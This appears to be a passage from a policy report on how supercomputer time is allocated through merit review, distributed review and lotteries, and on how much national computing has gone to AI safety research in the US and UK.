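Supporters of safety compute might cite the COVID-19 programs as evidence that supercomputer time can draw researchers into a neglected field. PRACE's fast track attracted more proposals in four months than either of two regular calls open to all sciences. Brase and colleagues report that the American consortium created new groups of supercomputer users. Medical researchers made little use of it at first, but their share grew as more of them developed suitable methods and data.

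But scientists had strong reasons to study COVID-19 in 2020, with or without a supercomputer. Companies were also supporting this work. Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute, Microsoft had given a grant to the University of Washington's medical school, and Amazon had started a program for diagnostic tests. The consortium's computers made some of the research possible or faster, but applicants had usually decided to work on the virus before they applied.

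The differences between fields are more informative, because the whole world faced the same emergency. Molecular biologists and drug designers had used supercomputers for years, and they responded quickly on both continents. Epidemiologists and clinical researchers had at least as much reason to respond but were less ready to use the machines. The American and European organizers reached this conclusion separately and had no obvious motive to exaggerate a weakness in their own programs. Their experience suggests that offering supercomputer time helps researchers most when they already have suitable software, data and skills. PRACE's help with placing projects on smaller machines met some of the other researchers' needs, but it could not supply missing patient data.

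Boudou and McKeon's study of XSEDE provides stronger evidence that extra computing time makes projects more productive. But all of the projects had already applied for and won time, so the study can't show whether offering computing time would attract people from another field.

Genesis is even less suited to answering that question. Its teams receive grants, AI models, computing and a connection with a presidential initiative, and the first of them have had only a few months to work. If they produce a great deal, the computers will be one of several plausible reasons. ALCC changes fewer things at once, but the DOE would have to follow its unsuccessful applicants to learn what the computer time added. It could start with those just below the cutoff, who are the most similar to the winners. The allocation was steering research if many of them gave up the subject, but it mostly gave the winners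 a better computer if they carried on with the same research on other machines.

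## How well does merit review choose, and what does it cost?

INCITE, ALCC and PRACE rely on experts to pick the proposals that will produce the best science. Reviewers may disagree about which proposals those are, or agree on ones that turn out no better than the rest. Reviewing may also take more labor than the better choices are worth. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from research grants and telescope time. Telescope time is the closer comparison because astronomers also compete for hours on a shared machine, although their reviewers don't have to judge whether software will run well on thousands of GPUs.

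### Do reviewers agree?

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability ranges from 0, where one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's for the same application, to 1, where all reviewers give an application the same score.

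The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at one funder to 0.29 at another. Averaging several reviews cancels out some of the disagreement, according to a standard formula:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers. The funder with the lowest r used an average of 4.58 reviewers per application, so the reliability of their average score was 0.82 ÷ 1.64 = 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, that funder would need 14 reviewers per application, and the funder with the highest r would need eight. PRACE used three outside experts per proposal. If they agreed only as often as the Norwegian reviewers, their average score had a reliability between 0.40 and 0.55.

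Better reviewers may not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that subject experts' scores differed by about 15 percent more than those of general panel members, though they had expected the experts to agree more. Consistently unusual reviewers accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some disagreement is also useful, because reviewers with different backgrounds notice different strengths and weaknesses.

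Astronomers disagree about as much. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) covers more than 20,000 proposals to use ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile. For pairs of proposals assessed by the same two reviewers, it reports how often both reviewers preferred the same one. Reviewers choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time. Those working alone agreed 56 to 57 percent of the time, and panel members who had met to discuss the proposals agreed 63 to 71 percent.

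Discussion helps the members of a panel agree with each other, but another panel might still choose differently. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang 2026) cites an experiment in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 grant proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it.

Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of weaker grant applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Merit review is therefore probably better at removing poor proposals than at choosing among good ones. INCITE's panels may often have to choose among good proposals, since most applicants have already tested their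 code on the machine.

One large European program is an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications for these EU research grants. It suggests that this was partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal was good, the agreement is weaker evidence that reviewers choose well, because they could give similar scores without agreeing on which proposals were best.

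### Do scores predict results?

The best-known evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. An earlier analysis found that NIH grants with better review scores led to more citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores in the best 20 percent, and found that the scores poorly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones.

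Wang cites a similar result for 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. When one grant produced a paper in the top tenth by citations and another did not, the first had the better review score about 52 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. But *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reports a moderate correlation between scores and later citations in another research program.

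All three studies are limited because they include only applications that won money. Gallo and colleagues could follow 227 projects out of 2,063 applications. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) report in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that the NIH funded 95 to 96 percent of applications with scores in the best tenth but only 17 percent of all applications. Reviewers might be very good at telling the best tenth from the worst half, but a study of only funded applications couldn't detect this.

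Wang got around this problem by studying papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes the review scores of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Many rejected papers appear elsewhere and collect citations. Wang took 10,625 of them and asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted up to 10 percent more papers than it did. Papers chosen by average review score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than papers drawn at random from the rejected pool. The advantage was 10.7 points when the conference could accept only 1 percent more.

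Wang also tested the idea behind a "golden ticket," which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than a random draw, once Wang accounted for the average score. The test used scores because no reviewer actually held a ticket.

These results are good evidence that reviewers' average scores help predict later success in a field close to AI safety. But the reviewers judged finished papers, which is easier than judging a plan. Wang could find citation records for only about 70 percent of the rejected papers, and citations measure attention better than importance.

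Telescope records allow a rough comparison between full competition and a quicker route. ALMA's director can grant up to 5 percent of observing time at any point in the year. *ALMA Publication Statistics* (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 percent of these discretionary projects led to a publication, compared with 69 percent of standard ones, and that the discretionary projects received significantly more citations. The director mostly uses this time to follow up unexpected discoveries, which would attract attention anyway. Still, choosing quickly does not seem to have produced worse projects.

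### What FAIR-Compute found about the labor of review

The most direct recent evidence on supercomputing comes from Britain. In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied how the country could allocate time across its separately run research computers. Between February and June 2026 they interviewed seven organizations: the operators of a university cluster at Queen Mary University of London, four national computing services (IRIS, JASMIN, DiRAC and EPCC), the public research funder UKRI, and the government's science department. They treated a claim as robust only if organizations with different incentives made it independently.

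Their survey is much weaker evidence. It had 16 questions and ten respondents, recruited through a conference, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Six of the ten ran or supported computing systems, and four worked for funders, policy bodies or institutions. The respondents could describe how researchers behave, but they were not a sample of researchers. They reported that users routinely ask for more running time than their jobs need. They disagreed about what makes an allocation fair. Some thought it should reward scientific merit, while others thought fairness meant equal access, a return on funding or serving national priorities.

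Operators said in interviews that human review, more than a lack of hardware, was the main limit on how many applications they could handle. IRIS and DiRAC both take months to go from a call for proposals to a decision. DiRAC, which serves astronomy and theoretical physics, assesses about 67 applications per round. It tests the science and the need for computing separately, and an application must pass both tests. Zachariadis and colleagues call this "double jeopardy." American grantees used the same term in 1995, but at DiRAC both tests are for computer time. Separate tests add work, but they make sense because an important question may not need a supercomputer, and a very efficient program may address a trivial question.

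Operators estimated that allocation reviews take about 60 to 100 person-hours, but Zachariadis and colleagues do not specify whether this covers one application or a whole round. If it covers a round of 67 applications, each application would take between 54 and 90 minutes. If it covers one application, a round of that size would take 4,020 to 6,700 hours, or roughly two to four years of one person's full-time work. Neither estimate includes the time applicants spend writing proposals and running tests.

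Zachariadis and colleagues recommend keeping standard peer review but adding a quick route for small, exploratory and early-career requests, at a cost of about £30,000 a year. ACCESS and EuroHPC JU already have such routes.

### Busy machines and productive machines

FAIR-Compute distinguishes occupancy, the computing capacity that jobs reserve, from utilization, the part of it that does useful computing. Dividing utilization by occupancy gives a simple measure of efficiency. Suppose a team reserves 100 nodes for 10 hours, but its program keeps them working for the equivalent of only 600 node-hours:

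efficiency = 600 node-hours ÷ 1,000 node-hours = 0.6

Most operators charge the team for all 1,000 node-hours, so their records show a fully occupied machine even though two fifths of the reserved capacity produced nothing. Figures on unused allocations, such as those Simakov and colleagues compiled for XSEDE, can't reveal this waste.

DiRAC's operators regard utilization of 85 to 90 percent as an economic necessity, and electricity accounts for about £2 million of the service's £5.5 million annual operating budget. But one director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the science obtained from an allocation was "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used." This is one experienced person's judgment, and the researchers did not measure the correlation.

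Other evidence suggests that the remark is true of individual projects but not of large groups, where more time produces more science on average. Under XSEDE, projects that received more of their recommended time published more papers. At ALMA, Stoehr and colleagues found that average citations per observing hour stayed roughly constant across projects whose sizes differed by a factor of a thousand. But the hours a single team used are a poor guide to what it achieved. Only 52 percent of ALMA's observing hours had contributed to any publication by the end of 2024, although some of the newer data will still lead to papers.

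Zachariadis and colleagues also simulated 500 jobs, each with a deadline and an assigned scientific value. A schedule made with full knowledge of the jobs finished them all on time, preserving all 2,388 units of value, with the machine 61 percent busy. Simpler rules, such as running jobs in order of arrival, kept the machine 82 percent busy but preserved only 1,552 to 1,612 units. The values were invented, so the simulation shows that a busier machine can be less useful, but not how much value real machines lose this way.

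The researchers wanted to use real British job records, but no operator could release them on workable terms in time. Their first recommendation is a common record of what each job requested and what it used.

### Letting applicants review one another

In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had 113 telescope proposals on his desk and three weeks to assess them. At 20 minutes each, they would take a full working week. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed distributed review, in which everyone who applies for time must rank a small set of the other proposals. A scoring rule then combines the rankings into one list. With ten proposals in a set, for example, first place could earn nine points and last place none.

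Under Merrifield and Saari's proposal, anyone who failed to submit reviews would lose their own application. Applicants whose rankings came close to the final consensus would move up the list, as a reward for careful work. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) warns that this reward could penalize honest differences of opinion. ALMA adopted the penalty for missing reviews but not the reward.

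The European Southern Observatory (ESO) tried distributed peer review in 2018 alongside its regular committee, but the results did not affect who got telescope time. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports that 167 of the 172 volunteers finished their reviews. The researchers repeatedly split each proposal's reviewers into two groups of three. When one group placed a proposal in the top quarter, the other did so about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. *Peer-review under review* (Patat, 2018) found the same figure for ESO's regular reviewers before their meetings.

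ALMA then adopted distributed review for most proposals in 2021 and for nearly all the next year. Each team names one member to rank ten proposals. In the first year, teams submitted 1,497 proposals, and ALMA rejected only one because of missing reviews. The figures below, from Carpenter and Corvillón, show how the work changed.

| | Panels, 2019 | Distributed review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,759 | 1,595 |
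| Reviewers | 158 | 1,106 |
| Individual reviews | 10,702 | 15,931 |
| Reviews per proposal | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 68 | 14 |

Distributed review produced about 50% more reviews for slightly fewer proposals. It avoided travel and meetings, and nobody had to read a hundred proposals, but astronomers as a whole may not have spent less time reviewing.

The rankings changed little. Carpenter and Corvillón found that under distributed review, reviewers' opinions of a typical proposal were spread 1.5 percent wider than panelists' opinions before discussion and about 9 percent wider than panelists' opinions after it. The top proposals covered a similar range of topics under both systems. However, ALMA began hiding applicants' identities at the same time, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of distributed review. They also did not compare the research that followed under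 each system.

About a quarter of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. Fellow reviewers rated 10 percent of the written comments as low quality. Each team receives ten reviews, so it has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one bad review. No chair or panel corrects careless reviewers. ESO's trial also exposed confidential ideas to 167 people instead of 78.

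Reviewers would also have more to gain by marking down rivals in a smaller competition. An ALMA reviewer sees ten of about 1,600 proposals and gains almost nothing by doing so, but a reviewer who saw ten of INCITE's 143 proposals would be judging 7 percent of the field. INCITE would still need its own staff to assess whether each team's code was ready.

### AI in proposals and reviews

ALMA lets applicants use generative AI to prepare proposals, as long as they take responsibility for the content. Carpenter and Corvillón considered whether AI language tools explained the improved rankings of proposals led from East Asia under distributed review. The improvement began in 2022, before these tools were widely available, so the tools cannot have started it, though they may have contributed later. This is only indirect evidence about AI-written proposals, and it doesn't show whether they lead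 to better or worse research.

If AI makes proposals much easier to write, programs may receive more of them, which would increase a panel's workload. Distributed review offers some protection because each team must complete ten reviews for every proposal it submits. That protection would weaken if reviewers used AI to produce the reviews with little thought.

Since 2023 ALMA has used machine learning to help assign proposals to reviewers, inferring reviewers' expertise from their own past proposals. *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (2024) reports that the software's matches correlated strongly with reviewers' own ratings of their expertise. The software assigns proposals with few suitable reviewers first.

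It is less clear whether better matching of reviewers to proposals improves the reviews. In ESO's trial, applicants seldom rated experts' comments unhelpful or non-experts' comments very helpful. In ALMA's 2025 survey, 228 reviewers rated comments without knowing who wrote them, and the writer's expertise made little difference to the ratings.

### The case for drawing lots

Partial randomization is a draw among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Its supporters argue that chance already decides many results. Wang cites an Australian study of 2,705 grant applications, of which 620 won funding. With different reviewers, 59 percent of the winners would sometimes have lost, and only 9 percent of all applicants would have won every time. An open draw makes the role of chance explicit. It may also give unconventional proposals better odds, since a cautious panel can't mark them down once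 they have passed the threshold.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that draw lots this way. The UK has also used partial randomization to allocate national computer time. The paper's objection is that a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. If 20 proposals pass the threshold and there are ten awards, the best has the same 50 percent chance as the worst.

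A narrower draw largely avoids this problem. The funder could support the six clear favorites, reject the six weakest and draw four winners from the eight in between. Researchers who studied the Swiss National Science Foundation's scores recommended a similar approach, using a draw only where the ranking is too uncertain to separate proposals.

Wang's study offers another argument against lotteries, because choosing by average score worked better than a lottery even among rejected papers. But the lottery included every rejected paper, good or bad, so the result is strong evidence against drawing lots without review and much weaker evidence against a draw among proposals with nearly equal scores.

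Researchers seem willing to accept a draw after review. Wang reports that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favored randomization by about two to one, while scientists in another survey opposed pure lotteries but accepted a draw once reviewers had screened the proposals. But a draw at that stage saves little labor, because reviewers have already read every proposal. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study that linked holding the lottery before peer review, as one German funding line did, to lower estimated costs and a higher share of women.

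Computing programs can also give every good project fewer hours, as XSEDE did when its machines were oversubscribed, an option that grant funders often lack. This works until the cuts leave teams with too few hours to answer their research questions. At that point, a lottery that gives some teams their full request could produce more science than an equal cut for everyone.

### What benefit-cost ratios measure

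Published estimates of the returns on supercomputers are large. Zachariadis and colleagues report that London Economics estimated the benefits of the British research council EPSRC's investments over ten years at 6.5 to 19.5 times their cost. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, reported benefits of nine times the cost for its own supercomputing program. The two estimates use different methods, and Zachariadis and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

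Both ratios measure the return on a whole investment. The Met Office's figure compares its program with doing nothing, and its machine mainly serves its own forecasters, so the figure provides almost no evidence about competitive review. EPSRC's machines could have earned a high return even if the council had chosen among competent applicants at random. To attribute part of the return to merit review, an evaluator would have to compare the same machine under different allocation methods.

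Studies of publications have similar limits. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) discusses a claim that papers based on XSEDE's machines receive more citations than similar papers, but criticizes the underlying study because of problems with accessing the data and repeating the analysis. It also cites research that found more publications and grant income at universities with very large computers. Successful universities can more easily afford such machines, so the computers may not be the cause.

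A rough calculation shows how much merit review would have to achieve to pay for itself. At one meeting, XSEDE awarded time worth $16.2 million to 150 projects, or $108,000 each. Suppose that reviewing takes 100 hours per application at $100 an hour, and that 70 percent of applications succeed:

1. Each application costs 100 × $100 = $10,000 to review.
2. Each award therefore costs $10,000 ÷ 0.7 = about $14,300 in reviewers' time.
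3. $14,300 ÷ $108,000 = 13 percent of the value of the computer time.

If the science is worth only what the computer time cost, review must make it 13 percent more valuable than a free selection method would to justify its own cost. If the 100 hours instead cover a whole round of 67 applications, the required improvement falls to about 0.2 percent. If the science is worth 6.5 times the cost of the computer time, the 13 percent requirement falls to about 2 percent.

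## What happened when AI safety work received national computer time?

AI safety researchers have seldom used national supercomputers, so only a few cases show how allocation serves their work. In 2023 INCITE gave supercomputer time to a team whose stated goal included AI safety. In 2024 the NAIRR pilot put safe and trustworthy AI first in its opening call for proposals. In 2025 the UK government promised to reserve computing power for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for risks.

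INCITE was an open competition in which applicants chose to include AI safety work. The NAIRR pilot made safety a mission priority, and the UK reserved computing capacity for it.

### An INCITE award with safety in its goal

Irina Rish, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led a 2022 proposal to build large, general-purpose AI models. According to the project's web page, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, her team won 5.9 million GPU-hours on the Summit supercomputer. That was enough to use all of Summit's roughly 27,500 GPUs for about nine days. The GPUs were Nvidia V100s, which are two generations older than the H100.

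The original partners included IBM Research, Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Center, and LAION and EleutherAI, two groups that promote open AI research. They wanted to move AI from narrow tasks toward broad abilities while "ensuring AI Safety and alignment with human values." They planned to study scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as they grow. They would then extend their models beyond text and images, develop models that keep learning, and apply them to healthcare and brain imaging.

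The project's summary describes no safety experiments, such as testing models for harmful behavior or comparing ways to prevent it. The project's closest practical link to safety was a promise to release the models publicly so that other researchers could study their strengths and weaknesses.

The table shows the main results, as Rish's laboratory describes them in CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects*.

| Project | What the team did | Link to safety |
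|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE | Trained language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters | Indirect: outsiders can study the models |
| INCITE 9B | Trained three models with 9 billion parameters to find cheaper ways of updating them | No stated link |
| Robin | Built models that answer questions about images | The team expressed an interest in alignment and ethics |
| Aligning vision-language models | Wrote two papers on making such models behave ethically | Direct |
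| Lag-Llama | Built a model that forecasts how quantities change over time | No stated link |

The team trained the RedPajama-INCITE models in April and May 2023, each on a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Partners then fine-tuned the models, training them further on selected examples so that they could follow instructions and hold conversations. According to the laboratory, the smaller model was the best of its size when it was released, and the larger one led its class after fine-tuning. Users were downloading each model thousands of times a month.

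The team used the 9-billion-parameter models to study how to update a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers often retrain from scratch because a model trained only on new data tends to forget what it learned from older data. The team found that if it raised the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, and then lowered it again, the model improved on the new data and forgot relatively little. This makes models cheaper to keep up to date but doesn't make them safer.

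The alignment work produced much less. The laboratory's page still has "TBA" in place of a summary of it. One of the two papers appeared at a workshop in 2023. The other dates from 2022 and began as a class project, so it cannot have resulted from the 2023 award.

The project looks successful by INCITE's usual standard of scientific impact, because the team quickly produced open models that many people used. It did far less for AI safety. Open-weight models help interpretability researchers, and the RedPajama training data was also public. But other organizations released open models the same year, including Llama 2 and Falcon, so safety researchers would have had models to study without this award. Open release can also help people remove a model's safeguards.

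The laboratory doesn't say how many GPU-hours each project used. A small share of GPU-hours for alignment would not prove neglect, since fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Still, the results closely follow the technical plan, which mostly left out safety. A funder that wanted safety research would have needed to ask for specific experiments, because a team can sincerely hold a broad goal and still spend its time on something else.

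### How many INCITE projects in 2026 concern AI safety?

This count includes a project as AI safety work if its title or research summary states an aim of making AI systems safer. These aims include getting models to act as people intend, testing them for dangerous behavior, and preventing accidents or misuse. Interpretability research counts if it serves one of these purposes. Using AI to make something else safer does not count.

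By this rule, none of the 75 fact sheets that INCITE published for 2026 describes an AI safety project.

A keyword search would have wrongly counted some projects as AI safety work. Ron Dror's project has "safer" in its title, but it concerns medicines. Daniel Jacobson's group at Oak Ridge is training a "mechanistic" language model. Safety researchers use that word for the study of a model's inner workings, but Jacobson's group is referring to the mechanisms of living cells. It will adapt a model with 400 billion parameters to reason about networks of genes and proteins.

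A looser rule would count any project that mentions making an AI model aligned, explainable or trustworthy. Three would then qualify:

- AuroraGPT, which plans models with 8 billion to over 400 billion parameters, will use reinforcement learning to produce "aligned chat-based interfaces" for scientists.
- Silvia Crivelli's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is building a model of veterans' health records to help identify patients at risk of suicide. It will also develop ways to explain the model's behavior to doctors.
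- Pei Zhang's group at Oak Ridge is building what it calls a trustworthy model of turbulence.

These three projects received about 4.5 million node-hours, or 6.5 percent of the total, and AuroraGPT received two thirds of those hours. Much less of that time went to safety, because all three teams are mainly building models for science or medicine.

INCITE has supported other work on language models themselves. According to ALCF's project summary, *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models*, Abhinav Bhatele's group at the University of Maryland won time on Polaris, Aurora and Frontier. The group planned to train models more efficiently across many GPUs and to design models that need less memory, so that small academic laboratories could use them. Safety researchers in those laboratories might benefit, but the summary lists no safety aim.

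The count of zero shows that an open competition with no mission priority can support a great deal of AI research without supporting any project mainly about safety. It does not show that INCITE's reviewers reject safety research. INCITE does not publish unsuccessful proposals, so there may have been none on safety. Researchers with modest experiments would also have had good reason not to apply, given the size of the awards. The fact sheets are short, and a team could be running safety tests that it didn't mention.

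### The NAIRR pilot's first call

The NAIRR pilot took a more direct approach. In its instructions for the first call, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI and named five types of research aim:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate, valid and reliable while controlling bias
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
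- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone designs inputs to make a model fail
- assuring that models act in line with societal values and obey safety guarantees

Projects in healthcare, environmental and infrastructure sustainability, AI education and other fields came second. Applicants wrote proposals of up to three pages and were expected to finish their projects within six months.

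These aims cover a lot of ordinary AI research. Almost anyone who builds a medical or scientific model wants it to be accurate and reliable. A team could therefore satisfy the theme without studying how an AI system might cause serious harm.

Reviewers considered each proposal's fit with the theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for advanced computing, resource estimates and the team's experience. These criteria were similar to the COVID-19 consortium's, except that they did not include how much good a project might do, so proposals did not have to show how much they would improve safety.

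The pilot also required open, publishable results. This suits most safety research, but some evaluations produce details that researchers should not publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with an attack.

### The first 35 projects

The first awards came in May 2024. Of the 35 projects, 27 received time on NSF-funded machines and eight on Department of Energy (DOE) systems, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). The department gave examples of project topics but did not say how many projects covered each. The table sorts these examples using the same definition of AI safety as the INCITE count.

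| Category | Examples in the announcement |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Safety and security of language models; detecting deepfakes |
| Privacy and data security | Private and federated models; synthetic data that protects privacy; securing medical images |
| Uses of AI in other fields | Mapping permafrost damage; a model for aquatic sciences; identifying farm pests; medical diagnosis |

Federated models learn from several organizations' data without collecting it in one place. This work fits the pilot's aim of protecting privacy, but it does not necessarily make a model's behavior safer. Deepfake detection counts as safety in the table because it addresses misuse of AI, though a narrower definition might exclude it.

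The available evidence does not show exactly how many of the 35 projects were safety projects. The permafrost, aquatic and pest projects have no obvious connection to safety, so at most 32 could have been safety projects, and the true number was probably much lower. The priority given to safety did bring safety work into the program, and there is no comparable evidence for the 2026 INCITE awards. But the pilot's first round also supported a wide range of other research.

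### How much computing the pilot allocated

CSET estimated that the pilot's initial machines had a combined capacity of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second. It put the computing allocated to projects at about 3.2 yottaFLOPs, which is 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. The second figure is small compared with the first:

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ per second = about 849,000 seconds, or just under ten days

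All the projects together received the equivalent of ten days of the pilot's full capacity. NAIRR teams could use only part of the time on most of the machines, which also had other users.

CSET's figures also allow a comparison with Rish's award:

1. Summit supplied 87.5 percent of the pilot's capacity, or about 3.3 exaFLOPS. Divided among 27,500 GPUs, that is 120 trillion calculations per second each.
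2. At that speed, 5.9 million GPU-hours equal about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations.
3. That is roughly 80 percent of the 3.2 × 10²⁴ that CSET estimated for the whole pilot.

A single INCITE project received nearly as much computing as the entire national pilot had allocated by mid-2024. The comparison assumes that every chip ran at full speed, which never happens in practice. CSET also left out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not assigned to particular machines, so the pilot's real total was somewhat higher.

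CSET counted projects on every subject, so neither figure is an estimate of safety compute. Nobody appears to have published the share that went to safety.

Summit, the pilot's largest machine, was also poorly suited to small experiments. Researchers who wanted to use it had to propose work that needed at least 20 percent of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs at once. The pilot would lose most of its initial capacity when Summit retired that October.

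### How the priority changed

The pilot grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. When the DOE and NSF announced the first projects, they also opened a second opportunity, for AI research and education more broadly. Companies and nonprofit groups, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and EleutherAI, contributed computing, models or other tools. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued.

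In 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources.

Bruch lists four goals for NAIRR:

1. accelerate AI and discoveries that use it
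2. expand and train the AI workforce
3. increase the use of public and private resources
4. advance AI "interpretability, security and trust"

The safety-related goal, listed first in the 2024 call, was now listed last. The order alone is weak evidence of a shift in priorities, but other statements also suggest one. Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, said it was specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission. In its announcement, NSF emphasized scientific discovery and American leadership and did not mention AI safety.

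NAIRR still has interpretability and security among its official goals, whereas INCITE has no equivalent safety goals. The operations center's funding covers coordination, a national portal, training and user support, and other organizations supply most of the computers. Future calls for proposals will therefore matter more than the center's list of goals. NSF would not need to build anything new to give safety priority again, but it could also let the goal lapse without formally abolishing it.

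### Reserved computing for the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government chose to reserve computing for a safety institution instead of relying on a themed competition. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 and change how researchers get time on it. It said the old processes were slow and put keeping machines busy ahead of useful results.

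The roadmap guarantees "dedicated compute access" for the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and projects. Each body decides how to use its share. The institute's work includes evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analyzing the risks of frontier models. The government argued that the institute needed reliable computing in a trusted environment so that it could work independently and flexibly.

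Under this arrangement, unlike in a competition, the institute does not have to persuade a panel of chemists or physicists that a safety test matters, and it can change its plans when a company releases a new model. But no outside panel compares its projects with other uses of the same hours, so the quality of the research depends on the institute's own judgment.

The government did not say how many GPU-hours, or what share of either machine, it was promising the institute, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute receives a small allowance or a large part of AIRR. Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, left office in 2026, and the lack of a number makes it easy for a successor to reduce the guarantee.

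The institute's own account of its work on Isambard-AI was not easy to find in early December 2026, but there is evidence that it has shared access with outsiders. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, thanks the institute for time on Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) and writes that this support alone made the work possible.

This acknowledgment is the most direct evidence in any of the three cases that national computer time enabled a particular piece of alignment research. But it is only one acknowledgment, and the researchers had good reason to be generous to their host. They don't say how many hours they used or how the institute selected them. They also received credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and evaluate models, so the supercomputer met only part of their computing needs.

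The AI Security Institute supports other outside researchers through commercial cloud services. The UK government launched a funding program called the Alignment Project with grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The institute also offers grantees advice from its researchers and credits for using companies' AI models. These grants can pay for both staff and computing, so a team does not have to win two separate competitions.

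### What the UK's open calls favored

Researchers outside the institute can apply for time on AIRR through open calls, most of which favor subjects other than safety. The first was the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), which opened on June 30 and closed a week later. It prioritized fundamental AI research and AI for biology, materials, and defense and national security. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. A safety project might have qualified as fundamental research, though the government was especially interested in embodied AI, such as robots.

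Larger calls followed. The UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science* invited projects in the priority fields of its science strategy, and UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours for it. UKRI offered another 2 million through a broader Innovator route, described in its *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) then offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI alone.

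| Route | GPU-hours per project | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | Priority fields in the science strategy |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | AI research and development, with an interest in the government's five missions |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology |
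| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | First-time users and tests of code |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized companies |

AI safety is not a stated priority of any of these routes. The Innovator route was probably the easiest fit for a medium-sized safety project, because it covered new algorithms and software tools. Its limit of 150,000 GPU-hours was about a tenth of the maximum in the 2026 call.

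The 2026 call merged the Innovator route's topics into its AI for scientific discovery category. A safety team could try for a large award under that heading, but reviewers would score the application on how well it matched the call's priorities. A small team could start with the Gateway route, which UKRI opened to AI research generally. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists Gateway alongside the Rapid Access and open access routes.

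The Innovator and open access routes use distributed review and penalise missing reviews in the same way as ALMA. In the 2026 call, each applicant received up to five proposals to review. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal.

Both routes also use partial randomization. UKRI sorts the reviewed proposals into three tiers and gives time to the top tier first, using a lottery if there isn't enough for all of them. It then selects at random from the middle tier until the pool's budget runs out. Officials make the final decision.

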